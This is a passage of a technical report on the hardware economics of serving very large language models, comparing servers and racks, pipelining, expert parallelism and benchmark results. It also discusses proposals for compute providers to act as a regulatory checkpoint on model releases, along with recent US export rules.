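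Sending the data also takes time. A batch of 10,000 tokens, each with 7,000 two-byte numbers, comes to 140 megabytes, which takes about 40 microseconds to send over a rack's 72 network connections at 50 GB per second each. A hop should therefore take about a tenth of a millisecond if the software is well tuned, and four hops less than half a millisecond. If so, pipelining adds even less delay than Pope supposed.

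### What larger domains still provide

"Pipelining totally solves the capacity problem," Pope said, but larger domains help with bandwidth, because only one pipeline stage works on a token at a time. A GB200 rack reads its memory about 21 times as fast as an H100 server, because each chip reads 2.4 times as fast and the rack has nine times as many chips in one domain.

His other reason is longer contexts. Adding stages does not reduce the cache on each chip, so long conversations need more memory and bandwidth within each domain. This matters increasingly for agents, which accumulate a lot of text over long tasks.

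Earlier in the lecture, Pope said that the size of the domain limits total parameters, which sounds like Nesov's view. The later argument shows that this limit is on speed, because a very sparse model would run on a single H100 server, but slowly.

### Spreading each layer over many servers

Expert parallelism across servers shortens the time it takes to read the weights, which a pipeline does not do. Pope advises operators to keep expert parallelism within one domain, but DeepSeek served V3 with its experts spread across many domains of only eight chips each.

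The smallest unit for decode is 40 servers with 320 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each chip holds one expert per layer, and 64 of the chips hold spare copies of busy experts and the expert that every token uses. DeepSeek later used a smaller unit of 18 servers with 144 chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

At 8 bits per parameter, the model's 671 GB of weights would not fit in a single server's 640 GB of memory. In the 320-chip unit, each chip reads only 2 to 3 GB of expert weights, which takes less than a millisecond.

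In return, the operator has to run hundreds of chips together and find enough traffic for them. Data also have to cross the slow network twice in every layer. DeepSeek's theoretical figure of 14.8 milliseconds for these exchanges would take two-fifths of the 37.5 milliseconds that Nesov allows for a pass. A model with twice as many layers and twice as much data per token would need 59 milliseconds, well over his limit. Real exchanges are slower. Liu measured 60 microseconds for an outbound trip that could in principle take about 30. Nesov's doubt about using this design for the largest models is therefore reasonable at 80 tokens per second, but less so at lower speeds.

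DeepSeek has found ways to reduce the traffic or hide it behind computation. During training, it restricted V3's router so that each token's experts sat on at most four servers. For V4, it dropped this restriction and split the experts into small groups, so that a chip computes with one group while data for the next arrive. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, hiding the traffic completely requires 1 GB per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second.

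To hide communication completely behind computation, an H100 running at its full 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second would need about 320 GB per second of bandwidth, but the slow network between servers provides only 50. The H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules, performs 296 trillion operations per second and would need 48 GB per second, which the network can supply. A chip that spends much of its time reading memory computes more slowly and needs less bandwidth.

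The choice of layout also trades speed against the number of users. Liu calculated this tradeoff for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters on two H20 servers, with conversations of about 8,000 tokens. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix over all 16 chips, so every chip must store the whole cache of every conversation, and only about 70 conversations fit. With expert parallelism, each chip can store only the caches of its own conversations, and about 644 fit. But with only one user on the machines, tensor parallelism would produce answers 2.4 times faster.

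### Separate chips for attention and experts

Operators can also split each layer, running attention on one set of chips and the experts on another. This helps because larger batches make the experts much more efficient but do little to improve the efficiency of attention, the part of a layer that reads the KV cache. Without the experts, the attention chips have all their memory free for caches, so they can handle more conversations and send larger batches to the experts.

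This arrangement can work at a smaller scale than DeepSeek's. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes a model that was designed for it and needs 32 chips for decode, compared with 320 for DeepSeek-V3. The operator can also use different hardware for each of the two jobs.

The main drawback is constant traffic between the two groups of chips. Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in the SemiAnalysis report *Nvidia*, warn that this traffic can become the bottleneck when answers have to be fast. They describe a system in which NVIDIA pairs its usual chips with chips designed by Groq, whose technology NVIDIA has licensed.

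Each Groq chip has 500 MB of very fast on-chip memory, so a rack of 256 chips has 128 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, the 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 39 racks for its weights alone. The system is therefore better suited to producing faster answers at a premium price than to making very large models affordable.

### Smaller weights and caches

Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 8 halves their size and the time it takes to read them. Rounding a finished model's weights can make it less accurate, so DeepSeek rounded V4's expert weights to 4 bits before each use during the later stages of training, and the model adjusted to the errors. This adds work to training and, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, doesn't speed up the multiplications on current chips, which V4 still performs at 8 bits. Using 4-bit weights also doesn't raise Nesov's ceilings, because he already assumes them.

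Caches have shrunk much more than weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from DeepSeek-AI, describes a model whose main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about 1/79 as much as V3's. (The model also keeps a small cache for the most recent tokens, which does not grow with the conversation.) Several layers share one cache, and the model stores it at 4 bits. At 890 bytes per token, 10,000 conversations of 120,000 tokens each would take up about 1.1 TB and easily fit on the GB200 rack that could hold only about 1,000 with V3's cache.

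This eases the problem that pipelining leaves unsolved. DeepSeek reports only a slight loss of quality from the 4-bit cache. But a developer has to build the shared cache into the model before training, so the method does not help models that have already been trained.

Smaller caches also raise Nesov's ceilings, though not by much. If the caches took up no memory and no reading time, a GB200 pipeline could spend the whole 37.5 milliseconds reading weights. It would read 21.6 TB, which would raise the ceiling from 27 trillion parameters to 43 trillion. For H100 servers, the ceiling would rise from 1.3 trillion to about 2 trillion.

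### More tokens from each pass

Speculative decoding speeds up answers without changing the domain. The multi-token prediction in Nesov's calculation is one form of it. Each user gets faster answers, but the system's total output can fall slightly because the chips do extra arithmetic to check guessed tokens, some of which are wrong.

Nesov's figure of three tokens per pass is optimistic. Patel and colleagues put the usual result at 1.5 to 2. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's guess for one additional token is right 80% to 90% of the time, which makes output 1.8 times as fast. To produce 80 tokens per second at 1.8 tokens per pass, each pass could take at most 22.5 milliseconds. Nesov estimates that reading a GB200 rack's memory once takes 24 milliseconds, so even a single full rack would be too slow.

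### Releasing a smaller model instead

A developer can also keep its largest model in-house and release a smaller one trained to imitate it, a method called distillation. The public service then needs only enough hardware to run the smaller model.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the probabilities its teachers assign to each token. DeepSeek used it to combine more than ten specialist models into one, not to shrink a large model, but the method would suit a very large teacher. The teacher only processes text the student has already written, so it can handle many tokens at once and avoids slow decoding. DeepSeek keeps the teachers' weights in ordinary storage, loads them when needed, and says each teacher could have trillions of parameters.

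A distilled model may lack some of its teacher's abilities. DeepSeek's smaller models give an idea of how much ability a smaller model loses, although DeepSeek does not present them as distilled copies of larger ones. V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, matches the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on some agent tests and comes close on reasoning when allowed to reason for longer. It does worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

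The newer V4.1-Flash has 552 billion main parameters, which at 4 bits each would fill less than half of an H100 server's memory. Before the later stages of training, it performed about as well as V4-Pro had at the same point, with a third of the parameters. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model still trails "giant models" on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. A developer that releases a small model instead of a large one can therefore support most everyday uses on older hardware, but not necessarily offer the abilities that justified training the large model.

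### Accepting half the speed

Nesov's ceilings depend heavily on his target of 80 tokens per second. At 40 tokens per second, with three tokens per pass, each pass can last 75 milliseconds instead of 37.5. His bound on the time per pass, (N + 1) × T/2, still holds. Reading the caches still takes only T/2 over the whole pipeline, so all of the extra time can go to reading weights, and the number of domains can more than double.

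The table below shows the longest pipeline and the largest model, in trillions of parameters, under three sets of assumptions. It uses Nesov's reading times and his even split of memory between weights and caches.

| Domain | 80 tokens per second, 3 per pass | 40 tokens per second, 3 per pass | 40 tokens per second, 1.8 per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2 servers, 1.3 | 6 servers, 3.8 | 3 servers, 1.9 |
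| H200 server | 1 server, 1.1 | 4 servers, 4.5 | 2 servers, 2.3 |
| GB200 rack | 2 racks, 27 | 5 racks, 69 | 2 racks, 27 |
| GB300 rack | 1 rack, 20 | 3 racks, 62 | 1 rack, 20 |
| Rubin rack | 4 racks, 83 | 10 racks, 207 | 5 racks, 104 |

Four H200 servers could serve the 4.2-trillion-parameter model that exceeded Nesov's ceiling for 2024, but at half the speed, before counting network delays. If each of four hops took 3 milliseconds, in line with Pope's guess, the speed would fall from 40 tokens per second to about 34.

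The bound also leaves out arithmetic, which determines much of the price. The model would have about 530 billion active parameters, so each token would take about 1.06 trillion operations. At full 8-bit speed, the 32 chips in four H200 servers could produce about 60,000 tokens per second. At Pope's figure of $2 per chip per hour, a million tokens would cost about 30 cents. Real costs would be several times higher because chips fall short of their rated speed and some guesses are wrong. Even so, those costs would not rule out a commercial service.

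A GB200 rack could produce the same tokens for about 6 cents per million. The difference in cost comes from its chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic, not the size of its domain.

The result is less favourable at a realistic 1.8 tokens per pass, where four H200 servers would give each user 24 tokens per second. That is still faster than most people read, but a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens would take 14 minutes, compared with about four at 80 tokens per second. A developer could have released the 2024 model for ordinary conversation, but it would have been too slow for a product that reasons at length.

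### What Nesov and Pope still disagree on

Nesov has written that a company could serve a model across dozens of domains, and he describes his ceilings as soft. He thinks a model runs far more efficiently when it fits in one domain with room left for caches. For example, he expected a 10-trillion-parameter model to be manageable on Amazon's Trainium 2 systems but to run better on Google's larger domains.

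He and Pope also agree that pipelining solves the capacity problem and that each added stage lengthens the time spent reading weights, but they draw different conclusions about model size. Pope sets no minimum speed, so in his view a small domain slows a large model but does not rule it out. Pope also sees a "huge surplus" of memory in current racks, since a trillion-parameter model needs only about a terabyte, and says that manufacturers could have built chips with less.

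Nesov expects developers to use that surplus by adding parameters until answers become too slow. Beyond that point, he thinks more total parameters improve quality too little to justify much slower or more expensive service. His ceilings are therefore predictions about what developers will choose to release, and they are wrong if customers will accept a slower model for its abilities. If he is right about the size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI released a model that ran at no more than 44 tokens per second.

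## The view that compute providers can act as a checkpoint

Nesov and Pope ask what the hardware allows a developer to release, while some writers on AI governance focus on the companies that own it. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, so a government could require the companies that rent them out, known as compute providers, to check their customers and cut off those that break the rules. If the largest models run well only on racks that few companies own, those companies could in principle hold back a release until the model has passed safety tests.

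The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar scheme for the United States. Cloud companies would verify the identity of every customer who uses more than a set amount of computing, keep records, and report customers who fit the government's description of a high risk. Egan and Heim call the provider a "natural checkpoint" for rules that depend on such a threshold. They also point out that a provider can end a customer's access at any time, while a government cannot take back a chip after its export.

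*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for compute providers. Providers would protect models from theft, record who uses how much computing, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by limiting or ending access. Airlines already do much the same when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware is a better checkpoint than data or algorithms, which anyone with a copy can pass on. The paper calls computing power detectable, because large clusters take up buildings and draw a lot of electricity, and excludable, because the owner of a chip can stop others from using it. Computing power is also quantifiable, and only a few firms make the chips.

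All three works deal mainly with training. Egan and Heim leave large-scale deployment out of their scheme, though they suggest oversight could extend to it later. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls current practice "a governance of training" and argues that inference needs governance too, because models can now gain abilities from extra computing after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no comprehensive framework for governing inference.

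### How far the four properties apply to serving

A large training cluster is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite the example of 20,000 H100s, which draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The five GB200 racks that could serve the 10-trillion-parameter model to a million users draw only about 0.7 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary data centre among other machines. The European Union requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy performance, but those figures do not identify customers or models. A leading company's whole service, which can draw more than a gigawatt, is much easier to find. Outsiders can therefore tell that a company serves models on a large scale, but not whether it has added a new one.

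The power to deny access to chips is in one way stronger over serving a model than over training it. Once a training run ends, the developer has the weights, and no provider can undo the work by withholding chips. A public service needs chips every day, so a provider can stop it at any time.

But the developer can copy the weights to another company's machines. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as very hard to move, because its chips must stay closely synchronized. It rates inference as moderately portable, because operators can replicate a service but need to keep it near its users. In the example, each rack serves its own share of the users independently, so a developer could rent one rack from each of five providers and stay below a limit that each provider applied separately. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information to catch customers who split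 up training runs. Providers would need to do this even more for serving, because it is so easy to split.

Providers can easily count chips, and they already bill by the chip-hour. They can multiply a customer's chips by rated speed and hours of use to get the customer's maximum possible computation, but the actual volume of a service may be far lower than that maximum allows. In the example, one GB200 rack produces about 11,000 tokens per second with a batch of 100 conversations and about 430,000 with a batch of 10,000. Measuring chip utilization would narrow the estimate.

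Thresholds designed for training would also miss most releases. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Reaching it takes about 38,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their rated 16-bit speed, although Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000. Five racks serving a million users would need more than two years of decode to reach the same total. The order also required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 140 GB200 racks at their 4-bit speed.

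Chip manufacture is equally concentrated whether customers train models or serve them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. However, few chip owners can offer tens of thousands of connected chips for a training run, whereas many could offer five racks, out of the tens of thousands sold, for serving a model.

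Checkpoints work better for larger models, because fewer providers can host a model that fills a rack than one that fits on a single server. Pipelining weakens this advantage by letting developers split a large model across ordinary servers. If only rack owners had to check releases, a developer could still serve the model this way to users who would accept slower answers.

### What a provider can see

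Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, about the data they collect. Providers generally know who pays, which machines a customer uses and for how long. Many also record power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are, to maintain and improve their services. By design, they do not normally inspect customers' code or data. The table below summarises what Heim and colleagues think a provider could establish under those conditions.

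| What a regulator would want to know | Evidence | Possible without seeing code or data? |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Identity documents, payment records, internet addresses | Probably, with thorough checks |
| How much computing the customer uses | Chip-hours, power use, counters on the chips | Yes |
| Whether the customer is training or serving | Network traffic, patterns of chip use | Probably, at large scale |
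| Which model the customer is serving | Code and weights | No |
| Whether the model passed a given test | Code, weights and test data | No |

The fourth row matters most for a release checkpoint. A provider might detect a much larger model from the amount of memory it fills, but a retrained model of the same size and design would leave the same traces as its predecessor, even if it had dangerous new abilities.

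The provider also can't easily tell public service from internal use. Sastry and colleagues note that serving customers requires constant internet traffic, while training clusters usually read data stored on site. This difference helps to separate serving from training, but not public from internal use, because a company's own staff and software agents also send requests and receive answers. Reinforcement learning is also hard to tell apart from public service, because much of the computation in both is decode.

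Even training and serving are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, automatic classifiers were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs with ten different model designs. But the researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could bring in a regulator.

Customers may also disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier that looks for hidden training using only physical readings that NVIDIA chips always provide, including when operators try to deceive it. The work is partly meant to support a proposed international agreement that would restrict training and allow inference. Under a release checkpoint, customers would instead have an incentive to make serving look like training or some other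 permitted work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as their computing patterns converge.

Confidential computing might fill the largest gap. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can certify what code and data the chip is using without revealing either. A developer could use it to prove that a model had passed a particular test, or that the weights it was serving matched the weights that evaluators had examined. Providers could then refuse to run any model above the threshold that lacked such proof. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

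### How a release checkpoint would work

None of the three main works sets out a full procedure for using compute providers as a checkpoint on releases, but Heim and colleagues propose most of the parts. They suggest that developers show government approval before putting a frontier model on the market, that providers limit computing until the approval arrives, and that providers be able to halt a deployment that is causing harm. The approval requirement would also give advance notice of a release.

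The developer would notify the regulator before serving a new model on more than a set number of racks. It would identify the model, submit test results and list the providers it planned to use. Each provider would check that the developer had filed the notice, compare the declared work with its own readings of traffic and chip use, and investigate any discrepancies. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers update their models often, so a definition that covered every update would swamp the regulator, while one limited to new pretraining runs would miss abilities that a model gained later.

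The regulator would then release capacity in steps. The table below illustrates this with example conditions for the 10-trillion-parameter model, assuming as before that one user in twenty is waiting for output at any moment.

| GB200 racks allowed | Users, with 12,000-token conversations | Users, with 120,000-token conversations | Condition for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 20,000 | Notice and the developer's own tests |
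| 5 | 1 million | 100,000 | Tests by outside evaluators |
| 50 | 10 million | 1 million | A month of service without a serious incident |

A limit on racks only roughly limits users, because shorter conversations or more compact caches can each increase the number of users a rack serves tenfold. The regulator would need to revise the steps as models needed less hardware to serve, just as Egan and Heim expect to revise their threshold as training becomes more efficient. The limit would also have to cover all providers together, or a developer could get one rack's allowance from each.

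After an incident, the regulator could order the providers to reduce the model's capacity or stop it. Sastry and colleagues compare this to shutting down the servers behind a website that sells illegal drugs when nobody can identify its owner. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible to cut off a customer's account, but not to cut off a single model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider acting alone would therefore have to stop the customer's older models too, and every business that relied on them would lose access. The regulator would probably order the developer to withdraw the model, and have the provider cut off the account only if that failed.

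### Objections and replies

Customers expect providers to keep their code, data and plans private. Heim and colleagues reply that the basic checks use information providers already hold, and that the rules would cover a small number of large companies, not ordinary users. Providers could also report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

This addresses concerns about code and data better than concerns about plans. A release notice reveals the launch date, and a request for racks reveals how much demand the developer expects. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator collecting such information would attract spies, and that staff who moved between the regulator and competing firms could take secrets with them.

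The problem is worse when the provider competes with the developer. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its Gemini models compete with Claude, so a notice sent through Google's cloud business could give a competitor early warning. A provider with discretion over approvals might also find reasons to delay a rival's model. The regulator could reduce both risks by receiving the notice itself and telling the provider only how many racks to allow.

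Heim and colleagues worry more about the opposite behaviour. Microsoft had close financial ties with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, so provider and customer both stood to gain from fast progress and from false reports. They propose rules to keep the two sides independent, protection for whistleblowers and, if necessary, the use of antitrust law to limit such partnerships. (How easily a provider could refuse a major customer also depends on their contracts.)

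Some developers own their data centres and have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its computing internal. They suggest licences for large operators, spot checks and a register of chip sales to show whether operators have declared all their hardware. These measures could work, but they amount to inspecting the developer directly. They lack the scheme's main attraction, which is an independent company that already sees the customer's usage and controls its access.

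A developer might also move its service to a country without such rules. Heim and colleagues propose an international body modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, and perhaps a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to its members. They acknowledge that such a club could damage the American chip industry and would work only while its members led in chipmaking.

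Sastry and colleagues make a more basic criticism of relying on deployment rules, which is that one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so a thief who stole the weights could run it unnoticed. Some harms also depend little on the number of users. A model that can help design a pathogen could help one of the 20,000 people in the smallest stage of the table, or an employee before any release. Capacity limits are more useful against faults that appear only in rare conversations, because they give the developer time to find those faults before millions of people use the model. For the gravest risks, Sastry and colleagues want oversight of training as well as deployment.

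### Legal duties in 2025 and 2026

The United States has so far used compute providers mainly to control foreign access to chips. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained very large models, but it did not require providers to check models before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

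The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since gone further in its export rules. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued days before the change of president, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if their services would help certain foreign-owned companies train advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the conditions for exporting certain chips to China. Under the Federal Register text, the recipient must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud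 bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

The most demanding rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already providing such computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

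BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or just over four GB200 racks, so the rule applies to services about as large as the million-user example. The rule also adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder for an operator to avoid the threshold by splitting a service across sites.

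The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, not on which model the customer runs or how it performed in safety tests. An American developer serving a new model to the public from rented racks does not need this licence. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave a legal reason for this gap: the president's emergency economic powers cover dealings with foreigners, while a lasting system for overseeing domestic developers through their providers would probably need new legislation.

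## What measurements say about serving on smaller domains

Nesov and Pope agree that a very large model runs more slowly and costs more on small domains. Their disagreement about releases depends on how large these differences are. A developer might accept double the cost for a better model but is unlikely to accept fifty times the cost. Erdil modelled the trade-off between cost and speed in 2025, and operators, chip makers and an independent benchmark have since published measurements.

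### Erdil's model of cost and speed

The inputs are a language model's design, its number format, the length of the conversations and the specifications of a chip. For each combination of batch size and number of chips, Erdil calculates:

> time per token = delays and transfers between chips + the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ operations per second)

The last part is the bound from Pope's lecture. The first part is the time chips spend waiting for each other. Using NVIDIA's software as a guide, Erdil assumes that each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds and that each doubling of the number of servers adds another 10. In a model with 61 layers and four exchanges per layer, each doubling adds 2.4 milliseconds to every token. Erdil multiplies the time by the rent of the chips to get the cost, then keeps only the combinations that no other combination beats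 on both cost and speed.

For short conversations, these delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20% at most. Erdil points to Groq's chips, which read their on-chip memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM but produce answers only two to three times as fast.

The table shows some of the results for H100 servers at $2 per chip per hour. Erdil assumes speculative decoding, with a small model whose guesses are right 80% of the time. The GPT-4 row relies on an outside description of that model's design.

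| Model | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |
| GPT-4, 16-bit | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |

The efficient set-up for DeepSeek-V3 uses almost seven servers, and the one for GPT-4 uses more than twelve. Both spread each layer's experts across servers, the layout that Nesov rules out for the largest models. Ignoring cost, DeepSeek-V3 could serve a single user at 215 tokens per second on 14 chips.

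Erdil compared the model with the prices and speeds of commercial services in 2024. Under a simplified version, the leading provider of two Llama 3 models ran at no less than half the highest possible speed and charged less than twice the cost of the chips. The full version at first failed for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, because the provider was faster and cheaper than the calculated limits. Adding speculative decoding, which roughly halves the time per token, resolved the discrepancy.

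This is a good fit for a model with few adjustable parts, but the Llama models are not mixture-of-experts models and fit in one or two servers. The rows in the table also depend on how much customers will pay for speed. Erdil assumed that a token's value rises with roughly the third or fourth power of the speed at which it is generated, because that matched the services being sold.

### Large services on eight-chip servers

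DeepSeek ran a popular commercial service on small domains, using V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size. Over 24 hours in early 2025, the service processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). More than half of the input came from stored caches. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

The service used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek estimated the day's cost at $87,072, assuming $2 per chip per hour. That is 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input. Dividing the total output rate by the speed per user gives an estimate of about 90,000 users receiving text at any moment.

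Outsiders soon came close to these results with open-source software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s in 12 servers, which handled prompts of 2,000 tokens. Some servers only read prompts (prefill), and others only wrote output (decode). Each prefill server read 52,300 tokens per second. Each decode server wrote 22,300, which works out to about 2,800 per chip, at a cost of 20 cents per million output tokens. In December 2025 the developers of vLLM, another open-source serving program, reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200.

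These systems were set up for high throughput. Faster answers are much harder to provide on old servers, especially when the model does not fit in one server. At 8 bits, DeepSeek-R1, like V3, is slightly too large for an H100 server but fits easily in an H200 server. SemiAnalysis tested R1 on both chips with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. At 50 tokens per second per user, each H200 handled 982 tokens per second at $0.34 per million tokens (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*), while each H100 handled only 74 tokens per second at $4.38 per million (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*).

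The H100 was therefore 13 times worse than the H200 at that speed, but only about half as good at each chip's best throughput. The H200 also reads memory 1.4 times as fast, and the two tests used different software, so the H100's smaller memory explains only part of the gap. Still, a model that is slightly too large for its domain can be cheap to serve slowly but very expensive at an ordinary speed.

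### The same chip in a server and in a rack

SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, a benchmark of serving on many systems. One of its tests, *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, comes close to isolating the effect of domain size. It compares eight-chip B200 servers with the GB200 rack in May 2026. Both use the same generation of chips, the same software, 4-bit weights and multi-token prediction, and both handle prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the number of tokens each chip handled per second, counting input and output together.

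| Tokens per second per user | B200 servers | GB200 rack | Rack's advantage in throughput | Rack's advantage in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12,292 | 14,125 | 1.15× | 1.01× |
| 60 | 9,185 | 11,017 | 1.20× | 1.06× |
| 75 | 6,968 | 9,379 | 1.35× | 1.19× |
| 100 | 3,047 | 6,781 | 2.23× | 1.96× |
| 125 | 941 | 4,130 | 4.39× | 3.87× |
| 150 | 583 | 1,922 | 3.30× | 2.91× |
| 200 | 332 | 432 | 1.30× | 1.15× |
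| 250 | 193 | 186 | 0.97× | 0.85× |

The rack's cost advantage is smaller because each of its chips costs 13% more per hour. At 25 tokens per second, the rack saves almost nothing. At 125, it costs about a quarter as much per token as the servers, and at 250 the servers are cheaper.

The layouts explain this pattern. At the lowest speeds, both systems spread each layer's experts over only four chips, and at the highest speeds over eight. A server can handle both layouts as well as a rack can. At speeds in between, the rack spread the experts over 32 chips, so each chip had fewer weights to read, and the fast links carried the extra traffic.

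The peak of 4.39 at 125 tokens per second is less certain than it looks because it relies on interpolation. The nearest listed rack measurements are at 91 and 164 tokens per second, where the rack's advantage was about 1.7 and 2.3.

None of the listed B200 set-ups spread a layer's experts over more than eight chips. SemiAnalysis argues that the traffic from doing so would overwhelm the slower network between servers. But DeepSeek served its model with its experts spread that widely in 2025, and a B200 set-up with the same layout might have narrowed the gap.

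NVIDIA published a similar comparison in *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism*, where spreading DeepSeek-R1's experts over 32 chips instead of 8 gave up to 1.8 times the throughput per chip at 100 tokens per second per user. This is a vendor's best-case figure for its own product, but it is lower than SemiAnalysis's 2.23 times at the same speed.

Spreading experts over more chips also makes the load more uneven. In *CRAFT*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) served the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 at 16 bits on clusters of older A100 servers. The load became less even as they went from six servers to twelve, because each chip held fewer experts and was less likely to have a balanced mix. In one layer of DeepSeek-R1, the busiest expert received more than 27 times the average load. Extra copies of busy experts help even out the load, but they leave less memory for caches.

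For a single user, software can matter more than the choice of hardware. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that runs all of decode as one continuous job instead of thousands of small ones. With the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 and 8,000-token prompts, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on one B200 server, compared with 181 for ordinary software on a GB300 rack. It served only one request at a time, so serving models this way would be a premium service. The result supports Erdil's finding that delays, not memory bandwidth, limit the speed of the fastest answers.

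### Larger models and longer conversations

In 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test that replays real coding-agent sessions. The median input is 140,000 tokens long, though most of it comes from caches. Throughput figures are high because they include this cached input.

The table compares servers and racks on AgentX, in tokens per second per chip. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro figures for B200 chips come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T* (2026), and those for the newer B300 also come from SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest model in these tests. Its results at 50 tokens per second come from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, last updated in August, and its result at 146 comes from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*.

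| Model | Tokens per second per user | Server | Rack | Rack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 110 | B200: 34,892 | GB200: 30,489 | 0.87× |
| V4-Pro | 169 | B200: 7,269 | GB200: 13,108 | 1.8× |
| V4-Pro | 227 | B200: 3,932 | GB200: 4,252 | 1.08× |
| V4-Pro | 90 | B300: 21,708 | GB300: 88,840 | 4.1× |
| V4-Pro | 155 | B300: 6,876 | GB300: 20,218 | 2.9× |
| V4-Pro | 220 | B300: 3,781 | GB300: 5,755 | 1.5× |
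| Kimi K3 | 50 | B200: 3,976 | GB200: 4,579 | 1.15× |
| Kimi K3 | 50 | B300: 6,083 | GB300: 8,047 | 1.3× |
| Kimi K3 | 146 | B200: 1,719 | GB200: 3,112 | 1.8× |

The rack's advantage again depends on speed, and it doesn't clearly grow with the size of the model. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 TB, which would nearly fill a B200 server's 1.5 TB of memory. Yet the rack's advantage at 50 tokens per second was only 15%, which suggests that a shortage of memory doesn't always cause a steep penalty.

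Smaller models have shown larger gaps. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip on the rack and 4,021 on single B200 servers, with 8,000-token prompts. The test did not include any setup that combined several B200 servers. On newer chips, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* puts the GB300 rack 3.6 times ahead of B300 servers when each user gets 61 tokens per second.

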